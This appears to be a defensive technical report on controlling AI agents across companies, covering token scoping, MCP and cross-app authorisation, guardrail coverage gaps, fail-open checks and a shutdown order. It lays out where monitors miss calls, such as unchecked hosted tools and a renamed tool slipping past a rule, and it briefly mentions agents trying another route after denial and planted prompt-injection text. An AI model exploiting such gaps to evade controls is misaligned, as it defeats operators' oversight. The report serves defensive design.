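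Ordinary tokens are rarely as specific as the fourth row requires. A scope is a short text label, and the specifications' examples, such as "files:read" and "chat.history", name a kind of data and sometimes an operation, but no particular record. Rich Authorization Requests, a later extension of OAuth, adds a structured field that could hold the customer's number. The authorisation server and the database must both support the extension, and the host, not the model, must supply the number.

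Tokens this narrow require an extra exchange for each task, and another when a task grows, for instance if the customer's parent company turns out to hold the contract. The extra exchanges seem worthwhile for confidential records but would be wasted effort for a public product catalogue.

### MCP's authorisation rules

The current rules for remote tools are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of MCP. They apply OAuth as follows:

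1. The client, the part of the host that connects to one tool server, calls the server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find the right authorisation server.
2. The client identifies itself to that authorisation server and opens a browser window, where the user approves the access.
3. The client receives a token and includes it in every HTTP request to the tool server.
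4. The tool server checks that the token was issued specifically for it and rejects any other.

Servers that follow these rules must check a token's audience and must not pass a client's token on to another service. The MCP server in front of the sales database therefore can't forward the assistant's token. It needs a separate one for the database, which it could get through a token exchange. If it uses a single database account instead, the account manager's identity doesn't reach the database. This is an easily missed drawback of making the database accept only the MCP server's account, which closes the direct route from the sandbox. The company can keep that restriction, but the MCP server should also pass on the user's identity or apply each user's limits itself.

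Several important things remain optional:

- Authorisation itself is optional, so a server can comply with MCP and accept requests from anyone.
- Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output are told not to follow these rules. They take credentials from their environment, where other code on the machine may be able to read them.
- Servers should tell the client which scopes a request needs, but they don't have to. If a server doesn't, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. The specification intends that list to be minimal, but a careless developer could advertise everything.
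- When a call needs more permission, the client should ask for the new scopes together with the ones it had requested before. This saves repeated approvals, but a long session tends to end with a broader token than any single step requires.

The July version also tightened the checks that stop a client from confusing one authorisation server with another. If a server's response names its issuer, the client must compare that name with the one it expected. If the name is missing, the client rejects the response only if the server has advertised that it includes one. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version. Clients must also store their credentials separately for each authorisation server and never reuse them with another, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

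*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six such changes and notes that none introduces a new concept, since OAuth deployments have dealt with the same problems for years. Staff at a company that already runs OAuth can therefore apply what they know, but MCP also inherits OAuth's gaps. The rules cover identifying the client application, but they don't require the token to specify the task or to list the agent separately from the user.

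### Access across company boundaries

In the usual OAuth flow, the account manager would approve a direct connection between the assistant and the mailing company. The first company's identity provider, the system that handles its staff logins, is not involved in that approval and has no record of it. An employee can connect an agent to a dozen outside services this way without the security team finding out.

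Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose to route such connections through the identity provider. The informal name is Cross-App Access, and an agent that uses outside tools is one of their listed use cases. For the renewal email it would work like this:

1. The account manager logs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider, which gives the assistant signed proof of the login.
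2. The assistant sends this proof back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the mailing company's authorisation server. The identity provider can refuse if company policy doesn't allow the connection.
3. The assistant presents the grant to the mailing company's authorisation server. That server applies its own rules, which may narrow or reject the request, and then issues an access token.
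4. The assistant calls the mailing agent with the token.

The first company can still block the connection centrally, and the second still decides what its token permits. The account manager doesn't have to approve anything in a browser at step 3, so they have one less prompt to deal with but also one less chance to notice something odd.

The arrangement works only if the mailing company already accepts logins from the first company's identity provider. Large business applications often do, but a small supplier may not. The mailing company also sets how long the final token lasts, so a short-lived grant can produce a long-lived token. In the draft's illustrative examples, the grant lasts 1,000 seconds and an access token lasts 24 hours.

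The draft leaves the agent's identity largely undefined. A request may include an actor token, but Parecki and colleagues set no rules for validating it or for putting the actor's name in the grant. They warn that a client could combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated actor's to overstate what that actor may do. They also say that the client application's identity can't be used in place of the actor's. If one application runs 20 agents, the mailing company may not be able to tell which one is calling.

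According to rohitraj.tech's developer guide *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), MCP has adopted the idea in an optional extension dated 18 June. The guide explains that an identity provider can use the extension to grant access to every approved server at login. This is convenient for staff, but the renewals assistant needs only two or three of those servers for any one task.

### Chains of agents

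The mailing agent might hand the email on to a delivery service run by a third company. An exchanged token can record this history by nesting one actor inside another:

```
subject:   the account manager
actor:     the mailing agent
           previous actor: the renewals assistant
audience:  the delivery service
```

The delivery service might want to accept only emails that began with an agent the first company had approved, but RFC 8693 doesn't allow it to use the token this way. The service must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. An authorisation server that can verify the earlier steps therefore has to apply any rule about the whole chain before the token is issued. The Cross-App Access grant doesn't help either, because nobody may reuse it at a further hop. The next company needs a new grant from an identity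 provider it trusts, or some other mechanism.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegations unless each has an explicit expiry time and the system records the chain of grants. An authorisation server can keep that record within one company, but when the chain spans three companies, each may hold a different part of it.

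Several proposals try to close the gap. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent the acting agent across token types, or to state whether the actor is a person or a program. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve a chain of actors across exchanges, some of which disclose the full chain to each recipient and others only part of it. The mailing company may prefer partial disclosure so that its customers don't learn which suppliers it uses.

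Two related mechanisms work mainly inside one organisation's systems. A workload identity is a short-lived credential that a platform issues to a running program, so nobody has to store a password for it. It can show which agent is calling, and the agent could use it as the actor token in an exchange. A transaction token carries the user's identity and the details of one request through a series of internal services, so the last service can check the same facts as the first. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has been drafting specifications for both.

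| Specification | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | A token that can identify both user and agent | Published IETF standard since January 2020 |
| MCP authorisation | A token bound to one tool server | Current version since July 2026; optional |
| Identity-assertion grant, by Parecki and colleagues | Access to another company's service through the identity provider | IETF working-group draft in late October 2026; that version was due to expire on 22 November |
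| Identity chaining across domains, on which that grant builds | A general pattern for carrying a grant between organisations | IETF working-group draft, version 12, in May 2026 |
| Actor profile, by McGuinness | A consistent way to represent the acting agent | Individual proposal from April 2026, due to expire on 1 November |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Rules for preserving and checking a chain | Individual proposal from June 2026, due to expire on 17 December |

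IETF drafts expire after six months unless their editors renew them, so an expired draft doesn't necessarily mean the work has stopped. An individual proposal is a much weaker sign of a future standard than a draft the working group has adopted, because anyone can submit one and the group may never adopt it. A company that buys an agent product in late 2026 can reasonably require token exchange and audience checks. It can ask about Cross-App Access, but it shouldn't count on two vendors' products handling a chain of agents the same way.

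### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to each client's Salesforce account, which held the client's sales records, and stored the OAuth tokens for those connections. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of these accounts.

Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the attacker had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and had later entered Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens. The attacker used them against clients' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products, were among those that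 confirmed that they had lost data.

The attacker also searched the copied records for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords that people had typed into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Google published its findings on 26 August. Two days later, it warned that the attacker had also read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. It advised clients to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

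The attacker's tokens were genuine and had the right audience, so Salesforce treated the attacker as Drift. The attack required neither a misbehaving model nor a breach of Salesforce itself. Adding an actor field wouldn't have helped, because it would also have named Drift. The main failure was in how Salesloft protected a store of credentials that gave access to hundreds of other companies' systems.

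Three measures would have limited the harm. Narrower permissions would have reduced what each token could export, since a website chat agent hardly needs the text of old support requests. Shorter token lifetimes would have helped if the attacker couldn't also renew the tokens. Binding each token to a private key would have prevented a thief who had only the token from using it. Parecki and colleagues include this as an option in their draft, but it would have worked against this attacker only if the keys had been stored outside the environment that held the tokens.

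The renewals assistant's company faces the same risk if it gives the mailing company's agent a lasting token for the sales database so that the agent can look up addresses. A break-in at the mailing company would then expose the customer records. It is safer to send the one address with the request and give the mailing agent no access to the database.

### Genuine identity, unwanted action

Suppose both companies do all of this well. The mailing company receives a valid token that identifies the account manager and the assistant, works only on the mailing company's server, permits one email to one customer and expires in five minutes. The email could still offer three extra months at the old price, which the account manager never agreed to.

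In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee who pasted in the harmful prompt was who they appeared to be, so even a perfect identity check would have passed every request. A record of who acted helps investigators find the session, but it doesn't show that the action was wrong.

A verified identity can add risk if the receiver relies on it too much. Anthropic describes this risk for agents that use other agents' work. If one agent summarizes an untrusted web page and a second agent treats the summary as coming from a trusted colleague, the second agent is more likely to trust any text planted on the page. A signature on the summary shows which agent produced it, but not where the content came from.

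The structured field in a token could narrow this gap a little. The host already computes a cryptographic hash of the exact call when the account manager approves the email. The authorisation server could put a hash of the approved recipient and text in the token. The mailing company's platform could then compare that hash with the email about to go out, and refuse to send it if either had changed. The first company can supply the hash on its own, but it depends on the mailing company to block the email.

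## Keeping a rule in force when work moves to another platform

To refuse an altered email, the mailing company has to apply the first company's rule in software the first company doesn't run. A company faces a smaller version of this problem when it runs agents on more than one product. Its security team may have a single rule about confidential data in outgoing email, but engineers have to write it as a function for one product, a shell script for another and a web service for a third.

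Microsoft says that companies have to rewrite the same policy for every agent framework they use, which leaves the security team with no single place to write or audit it. But even a faithful copy of a rule can fail on a second platform, which may stop the agent at different points, use other names for the same action, lack the history the rule needs, or let a call through when the check is slow.

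### What each product lets a customer block

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has three kinds of automatic check, called guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. A tool guardrail runs on the tools a developer has attached it to. If the renewals assistant hands work to a helper agent in the same program, the helper's tool calls go unchecked unless its tools have their own guardrails.

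According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails apply only to function tools, which the developer defines in code. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files. The Japanese version of the guide also lists handoffs from one agent to another as exempt. A handoff looks like a function tool to the model, but the library carries it out by a different route. Input guardrails can also act too late. By default they run alongside the model, so the agent may already have called a tool when a guardrail is triggered. Developers can make the guardrail finish before the model starts.

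Approvals cover some of what guardrails miss. A run can pause before a sensitive action until a person or a policy decides, even if the call comes from a nested agent. OpenAI suggests this for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. Security products built on guardrails tend to have the same gaps. For example, Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* lists hosted tools, MCP, agents used as tools, and computer and shell tools among the things its add-on doesn't cover.

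Claude Code has broader coverage. Its hooks are commands, web requests or model prompts that run at set moments. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes one that runs before a tool call and can block it, with one stated exception, the call that ends a conversation. The hook also runs when a subagent, a helper that Claude Code starts for part of a task, calls a tool. But cloud sessions don't read the user's own settings file on a laptop, so hooks in that file have no effect there. Users can't switch off hooks that administrators put in managed settings, but administrators still have to confirm that those settings reach every place the agent runs.

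Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no code, can send a proposed tool call to a web service that the customer chooses and wait for an answer before making the call. Microsoft says the service receives the recent conversation, the results of earlier tools, the identities of the user and agent, and the proposed arguments. That is more context than most gateways get. The platform skips the service for "classic" agents, which don't use a model to plan their steps. Zenity, which sells such a service, can monitor only the calls that Copilot Studio sends it, although it claims to monitor "every tool invocation".

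The table adds Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, whose Cedar rules sit at a gateway.

| Product | Can a check block the call first? | What the check misses | If the check fails or gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on function tools that have a guardrail | Hosted tools; built-in computer, shell and patch tools; handoffs | Depends on the developer's code; OpenAI advises blocking in security work |
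| Claude Code | Yes, with a hook | The call that ends a conversation | The call usually goes ahead; recent versions can block it |
| Copilot Studio | Yes | Classic agents | The call goes ahead by default after one second |
| Bedrock AgentCore | Yes, at the gateway | Calls that take another route | The engine denies a call that no rule permits |

LangChain's callback handlers serve the same purpose. Microsoft describes both these and OpenAI's guardrails as useful but specific to one framework. Products from the same company can also differ. Microsoft's Copilot Studio consults the outside service at one point, before a tool runs, while Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, offers four points.

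Platforms also differ in the answers they accept from a check. Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block". Pangea, a security vendor, warns that a customer's rule that would normally change the text only reports the problem on Copilot Studio and allows the request. A rule that removes the customer's discount from an email on one platform could therefore let the discount through on another, and the log would look as if the rule had worked. A rule that asks for the account manager's approval has no direct equivalent on Copilot Studio either. The service would have to block the email and leave the account manager to start again.

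### The same action under another name

Rules usually identify an action by its name. Anthropic's example hook for macOS and Linux blocks the deletion of whole folders. If the tool is Bash and the command starts with `rm`, the hook runs a script that looks for the dangerous option. Windows needs a second version because the agent can delete the same folder through the PowerShell tool with `Remove-Item`. If a company copies only the first version to its Windows laptops, no error appears, but the hook never matches a PowerShell deletion.

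The names of a tool's arguments can also differ between platforms. In the sample call that Microsoft published with its Agent Control Specification, the email tool has a `to` field. The sample in Microsoft's guide for Copilot Studio developers also has a `bcc` field for hidden recipients, and the service blocks the email because of an address in that field. A rule that checks only `to` would be adequate for the first tool but would miss the `bcc` address in the second.

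Tool names differ even more between companies. The first company's `send_email` call may reach the mailing company as a general task request, with the recipient and text somewhere in a paragraph of prose. A company can reduce the problem by writing rules about effects, such as "sends data outside", rather than tool names, and keeping a list of which tools have each effect. Someone then has to classify each new tool, and the engine should deny calls to unclassified tools.

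### History and labels that stay behind

Whether an email is safe can depend on what the agent read earlier, and the record of that reading is stored on the host where it happened. When the renewals assistant passes a draft to the mailing agent on a second platform, the record stays on the first host, because the second platform starts a new conversation that begins with the request.

History can be incomplete within one platform too. Microsoft's Copilot Studio interface makes the lists of recent messages and tool results optional, so a rule that relies on them needs a safe default for calls that omit them. Even the FORGE graph from Palumbo and colleagues would have gaps unless the mailing company contributed its records.

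A security label is more portable because it reduces the history to a word or two, but the two companies may not use the same labels. If the first company has four levels of secrecy and the mailing company has two, somebody has to decide which of the two levels "Sensitive" corresponds to. When an agent copies a sentence into an email, the sentence arrives without a label unless the surrounding software adds one.

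### Checks that fail open

Copilot Studio gives the outside service one second to answer. Customers can choose in the admin settings what happens if the service fails or answers late, and by default the agent continues. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the alternative. It lists an option to block, but a note on the same page says the call goes ahead after one second without an answer, and the developer guide also treats a late reply as approval. Pangea says the outcome depends on the customer's setting. A customer can check by deliberately stalling the service and seeing whether a harmless test call goes through.

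If the service misses the deadline on 0.5% of calls, an agent that makes 200 calls a minute makes about one unchecked call every minute. The deadline also rules out slower, more careful checks, such as Caper's trial runs or a person's approval.

Even if the first company's gateway blocks actions when a check breaks, its partner's platform may allow them when its own check breaks. An outage at the partner would then remove the only check on what happens after the hand-over.

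Microsoft Defender can serve as the outside service. If the customer hasn't connected it to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but shows no alerts in its portal, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. The security team may therefore not learn that somebody is attacking the agent.

### Tools that change and operators that needn't comply

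A rule about a remote tool is based on what the tool did when somebody approved it. Suppose the mailing company adds a feature that stores a copy of each message with an analytics supplier. The tool's name, description and arguments stay the same, so the first company's engine returns the same verdict. The first company can store a cryptographic hash of the tool's description and ask for a new approval whenever the description changes. This catches a change to the tool's code only if the operator also changes the description.

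The second operator may also have no duty to apply the rule. It has its own policies and many other customers, and it may not want to run code that a customer wrote. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an early draft, covers instructions that should constrain a running agent, such as orders to stop a task or replace a loose policy with a strict one. After such an instruction crosses several systems, each enforcement point that receives it may apply it, refuse it or fail to apply it, so the sender can't assume it was applied just because it arrived.

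### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Control Specification on 2 June as an open-source way to use the same rules with any agent framework. It shares the initials ACS with OWASP's Agent Control Standard. A company writes a manifest, a file that lists its rules and the points at which each one runs. There are eight such points:

| Point | What a rule can examine | Possible use for renewals |
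|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Configuration and environment | Refuse to start if the sandbox has a network connection |
| `input` | The user's request | Reject a request about another team's customer |
| `pre_model_call` | Everything about to go to the model | Keep confidential fields from the model provider |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the host acts on it | Stop a response that contains confidential values |
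| `pre_tool_call` | The tool's name and arguments | Check the email before the hand-over |
| `post_tool_call` | The tool's result, before the model receives it | Remove fields from the customer's record |
| `output` | The final answer | Check what the account manager will read |
| `agent_shutdown` | The state at the end of the session | Write a summary for auditors |

The third point is a useful addition because it covers the route to the model provider, which a tool gateway misses.

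At each point, the host passes ACS a snapshot that can include the user's roles, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of data the agent has read, and approvals. ACS turns it into a standard input with five parts: the name of the point, the item being checked (such as the call's arguments), the full snapshot, any classifier results, and facts about the tool. Rules can be written in Rego or, in the version within Microsoft's toolkit, Cedar.

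The June announcement has four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "warn" lets it proceed with a warning, "deny" blocks it, and "escalate" sends it to someone for approval. A rule could also attach an instruction to remove part of the text. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which documents the toolkit's version, makes this a fifth verdict called "transform". This set lacks "defer", which is one of Errico's five decisions, and its "warn" is equivalent to monitoring.

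Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* fails closed. If an error occurs while it evaluates a rule, it returns "deny" with a reason code reserved for errors. If a rule escalates and no approval system is available, the host has to block the action. But ACS only makes decisions and leaves enforcement to the host, so it can't stop a host that ignores a verdict or never asks for one.

Microsoft demonstrates the design with an agent that must not email outside recipients. In simplified form, the manifest contains this:

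```
rule:      email_policy
runs at:   pre_tool_call
examines:  the arguments of the tool call
tool:      send_email, cleared for "internal" data
```

One program in Python and one in JavaScript for Node.js load this manifest. Each submits the same call to `send_email` with an outside address, and each gets "deny". The verdicts match because both programs use the same compiled core and the same Rego rule. A company that moves an agent from a Python service to a Node service therefore doesn't have to translate the rule and risk a mistake. Microsoft also has tests that compare the verdicts of its .NET and Rust versions.

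ACS can intercept an agent's actions only at the points its framework already offers, so if OpenAI's library has no hook for a hosted tool, a rule at `pre_tool_call` presumably never runs for that tool. The specification fixes where a tool's name goes, but not what the name should be. ACS is still in public preview. IBM and KPMG, which tried it early, praise it on Microsoft's site, but these are endorsements from partners, not test results. Another partner, the network security vendor Aviatrix, cautions that a shared standard is only as strong as the layer that enforces it, though Aviatrix has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells that kind of product.

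### The same rule with and without the history

The email example is simple because its rule depends only on the recipient's address. The renewals rule also depends on whether the text came from confidential data. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so the host has to track where data came from and label its source in each snapshot.

Suppose both companies install the same manifest, with a rule that denies a call if the data's label is higher than the tool's clearance:

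| Part of the input | First company's host | Mailing company's host |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email`, cleared for Public data | `send_email`, cleared for Public data |
| Recipient | The customer's address | The customer's address |
| Text | "Your renewal total is $9,840." | "Your renewal total is $9,840." |
| Source label | Confidential | None |
| Verdict | Deny | Allow |

ACS guarantees the same verdict whenever the policy, the snapshot and any classifier results are the same. It can't guarantee that two hosts will describe the same email with the same snapshot. Here the snapshots differ, so both verdicts are correct under the specification even though only one protects the customer.

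Failing closed doesn't catch a missing label, because the missing label doesn't cause an error. In Rego, a prohibition that tests for a Confidential label doesn't match when the field is absent. If the policy allows whatever it doesn't prohibit, the email goes out. The rule can instead deny any call without a label, but that blocks every email from a host that doesn't track labels, and it doesn't protect against a host that labels everything Public.

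### A renewal that passes every check

Suppose the first company wrote its prohibition when it still sent its own email through a tool named `send_email`. It has since moved that work to the mailing company, whose agent accepts requests through `submit_task`, a call the security team has permitted for approved partners. The mailing company runs its agent on Copilot Studio with an outside checking service.

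The contract's public list price is $12,000, and the customer has a confidential discount of 18%. The renewal then goes like this:

| Step | Local check | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant reads the customer's record | The database checks the token | It names the account manager, the assistant and this customer |
| 2. Sandbox code calculates a total of $9,840 and puts it in the draft | The sandbox blocks outside connections | The code doesn't open one |
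| 3. The assistant passes the draft to the mailing agent | The host applies its rules | The prohibition covers `send_email`, and the call is `submit_task` to an approved partner |
| 4. The mailing company accepts the task | Its platform checks the token | It permits one email to this customer |
| 5. The mailing agent sends the email | The service looks for unknown recipients and confidential labels | The recipient is correct, and the text has no label |

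The company broke its own rule at step 3, when a confidential total reached another company. This happened even though no credential was stolen, no model followed planted text, and each check worked as its owner had set it up. Step 5 spread the total further, because anyone who knows the list price can work out the discount. If the service at step 5 had been too slow to answer, the default setting would have let the email go out anyway.

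The first company can fix this run on its own by listing `submit_task` among its tools with a clearance of Public and forbidding any call that carries data above the tool's clearance. The host will then deny step 3, provided the label followed the total from the sandbox into the draft.

In a second, harder run, the mailing company also prints invoices for the customer's finance department, so the first company lets this partner receive the total after all. The renewal notice goes to everyone at the customer who uses the product, and they aren't supposed to learn the price. The first company raises the partner's clearance and writes into the contract that the price must not be disclosed to those users. The mailing agent then has both jobs in its context and puts the total in the notice. At step 3 the first company's host rightly allows the transfer. After that, only a check at the mailing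 company could stop the email, but at step 5 its service has no label and no copy of the restriction, so it allows the email.

### Which remedies help

Buying everything from one vendor saves some translation work. But Copilot Studio and Foundry have different interception points even though both come from Microsoft, and the renewals company can't choose its partner's vendor. A single fault in one vendor's checks could also affect every agent at once if they all rely on that vendor.

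In principle, a shared gateway would be better. If both companies' agents sent every call through it, it could keep one history and apply one rule. But somebody would have to run it, it would hold confidential traffic from both companies, and the mailing company would face a similar request from each of its customers. A gateway at the first company's edge is more realistic. If it applied the rule to every outgoing call, whatever the call's name, it would catch the first run but not the second.

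Another approach is to install a vendor's software wherever agents run. Help Net Security's *Netzilo adds runtime governance for AI agents across major platforms* describes one such product. Netzilo says it provides the same visibility and response for every agent on AgentCore, Copilot Studio, LangGraph, Google's Vertex AI, laptops and phones, but the announcement gives no test results. Such software may well work on machines the company controls, where it can observe files and network connections directly. On a hosted product, it needs whatever access the operator grants. Even software on the same laptop can miss what an agent does, as with Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The renewals company also has no right to install anything on its partner's systems.

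Labels that travel with the data address the second run directly. In ACS, a verdict can already include labels for the host to store with the data it produces. The first company would send the total with a label such as "Confidential, invoice only", and the mailing company's host would include that label in its next snapshot. A digital signature can show that nobody changed the label on the way. For this to work, both companies have to agree on what the labels mean, and the mailing company has to keep them attached inside its own agent. Few companies do this even internally, so it will suit a long partnership better than a supplier that an employee connected recently.

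A check at the receiving resource requires less work from the partner, although the partner still has to build it and keep it switched on. The mailing company's mail server could refuse any message that doesn't match the hash of the approved text. This would stop the second run whatever happened inside the agent, and it wouldn't need labels or history. But it would also refuse harmless changes, such as an added greeting, so it suits fixed notices better than conversations.

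Contracts are the only remedy that creates a duty for the second operator. A useful contract would require the mailing company to block the action when a check fails, give notice before a tool changes, pass the same restrictions to its subcontractors, and let the customer run tests. A contract can't block an action, but without one the first company has no grounds to ask for the check on the mail server or for evidence that it works.

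For the renewals assistant, the easiest measure is to send less data. The mailing agent needs only a finished notice and an address. If the company sends the invoices itself, or gives that job to a separate agent with no access to the mailing list, the total and the notice are never in the same context. The company loses some of the convenience of having a partner handle everything, but it replaces a rule that the partner has to follow with a limit that the company can enforce by itself. Where the company still has to share confidential data, the contract should also name somebody who can stop the partner's agent at once, because a reply within one working day is of little use when an agent is making hundreds of calls a minute.

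## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access everywhere

Even if the mailing company's contact answers at once, the two companies have to know what to stop. A stop button may end only the loop in which the model chooses actions. For the renewals assistant, that could leave several things active:

- code in the sandbox, including processes that outlive the tool call that started them;
- scheduled jobs, and any supervisor program that restarts the agent when it stops;
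- sub-agents, which the assistant started for part of the task and which run their own loops;
- queued calls, such as an email awaiting approval or a task the mailing agent has accepted but not finished;
- access tokens that the sales database and other platforms still accept.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see the sub-agents an agent starts, so the host should record each one as it starts. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also called for ways to interrupt or halt agents, but it didn't set out an order for doing so.

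### A shutdown order

This order would suit the renewals assistant:

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deny all the agent's calls at every enforcement point | New calls that pass a check | Calls already sent; code on unchecked routes |
| 2. Disable its credentials, revoke its tokens and notify other platforms | New tokens; old ones, where the platform acts on the notice | Old tokens elsewhere, until they expire |
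| 3. Turn off schedules, triggers and automatic restarts | New runs | The current run |
| 4. Stop the loop and all sub-agents | New decisions by the models | Code they have started; queued calls |
| 5. Cut the sandbox's network connection and freeze it | Code in the sandbox | Jobs on other machines |
| 6. Cancel queued calls and tasks handed to partners | Work that nobody has carried out yet | Effects that have already occurred |

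Denying calls comes first because a single rule can do it within seconds. Notifying the other platforms comes next because they are likely to be the slowest to respond. Disabling restarts has to come before stopping the loop, or a supervisor program may start the agent again. The first four steps should run from one prepared command, because an agent that keeps running after a denial may try another route, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

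Freezing the sandbox instead of deleting it preserves its memory and files for investigators. Staff need their own credentials for the last step because the agent's credentials no longer work. A2A has a request to cancel a task, but the mailing agent may already have finished it or may not support cancellation.

Stopping an agent abruptly can leave records wrong. If an agent has marked a contract as renewed but hasn't sent the notice, somebody has to send it or change the record back. The host should therefore keep a list of unfinished tasks outside the agent.

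### Token expiry and revocation

An access token stops working when it expires or when the platform receiving it detects that it has been revoked. Some platforms check the token with the authorisation server on every call, so a revocation takes effect at the next call. Others only check the token's signature and expiry time locally, which is faster and works even when the authorisation server is down, but they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

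The host may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can use to get new access tokens. If the company revokes only the access token, the host can get another. The company therefore has to revoke the refresh token and block further token exchanges before it deals with the access tokens already issued.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete, and that extra rights granted for a sub-task end with it. This leaves less to revoke in an emergency. However, nobody knows exactly how long a job will take, so a token may expire too early and interrupt the work or, if given a generous margin, stay usable after the work is done.

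### Shared signals between platforms

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one platform to notify another of a security event. The sender and receiver agree on the types of event, the people or sessions they concern, and the method of delivery (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). The messages are called security event tokens, but unlike access tokens, they don't grant access. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events, including one for a revoked session.

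Withdrawing the renewals assistant's access would go like this:

1. The security team ends the assistant's session at the company's identity provider.
2. The identity provider sends a "session revoked" event to the sales database and the mailing company.
3. Each receiver verifies the message and finds the matching session.
4. Each receiver ends that session and refuses further calls.

As with other instructions that cross platforms, delivering a stop instruction doesn't guarantee that the receiver will carry it out, because the receiver also has to recognise the session. If the mailing company's records contain only the account manager's name, the company may end all of the manager's sessions or fail to find the right one.

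The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standards, approved the final versions in September 2025. Its *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that eight production-ready implementations worked with the standards at an event the following month. That December, *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) named Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint among the adopters. Tulshibagwale co-chairs the working group and is chief technology officer of SGNL, which also uses the standards, so he has an interest in their success.

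In late 2026, a company can buy products that support these standards, but it can't assume that any two will work together. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) specifies what both sides must implement to do so. The profile went out for final review in July, but on 15 September the working group decided to revise it and restart the process (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). The new reviews take 75 days before any vote, so a final version is unlikely before 2027.

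Lists of adopters are also a poor guide to whether a vendor's agent platform acts on the signals, since the vendor may support them only in its staff login system. A buyer should ask whether the product ends a running agent's session when an event arrives, and how quickly.

### How many calls get through

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls a minute and its token is valid for another hour. The agent can make 6,000 more calls (100 × 60) if the platform waits for the token to expire, but only 50 if the platform acts on a revocation signal within 30 seconds. If the signal never reaches a platform, the agent keeps its access there until the token expires.

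Now suppose the agent has access to four platforms:

| Platform | What ends the access | Time | Most further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | A new rule that denies everything | 6 seconds | 10 |
| Sales database | A shared signal | 30 seconds | 50 |
| Document store | Expiry of a five-minute token | 5 minutes | 500 |
| Mailing company | Expiry of a one-hour token | 60 minutes | 6,000 |

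If *r* is the agent's total call rate and *t₁* to *t₄* are the four times, the most calls it can still make is

*r* × max(*t₁*, *t₂*, *t₃*, *t₄*) = 100 × 60 = 6,000.

This limit depends on the slowest platform, because the agent can send all its calls there once the others refuse them. Making the sales database respond in five seconds wouldn't change the total. If a separate sub-agent made 100 calls a minute to each platform, the total would be the sum of the four figures, or 6,560 calls.

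A limit of 10 calls a minute would cut the 6,000 calls to 600. But the number of calls is a crude measure of harm, since one call might export the whole customer table while thousands of others read public prices. The company should therefore shorten the delay first on the platforms where a single call can do the most damage.

These figures start when somebody decides to stop the agent. The full exposure also includes the time to notice the problem and make that decision, which may be far longer.

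### Tracing one action through several platforms

To find out what the agent did in that time, investigators have to match records from different companies. Four fields matter most: a task identifier that all the platforms share, the acting agent, the user, and the decision taken. For one renewal, the records might look like this:

| Task | Platform | Acting agent | User | Action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
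| R-2041 | Sales database | Renewals assistant | Account manager | Read customer 4417 | Allowed |
| R-2041 | First company's host | Renewals assistant | Account manager | Hand over the notice | Allowed after approval |
| R-2041 | Mailing company | Mailing agent | Account manager | Send the notice | Allowed |

The identifier connects the last row to the first two even though a different agent sent the email. Without it, investigators would have to match times and recipients, which is unreliable when the assistant handles many renewals at once. The decision field matters because a sent email doesn't show that anybody checked it. The signed receipts that Errico requires could serve as these records if they also include the shared identifier.

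The host should create the identifier and attach it to every call, sub-agent and queued job, since a model could omit or change it. The identifier helps staff find everything they have to stop. However, another program could copy it, so investigators should compare it with the identities in the signed tokens.

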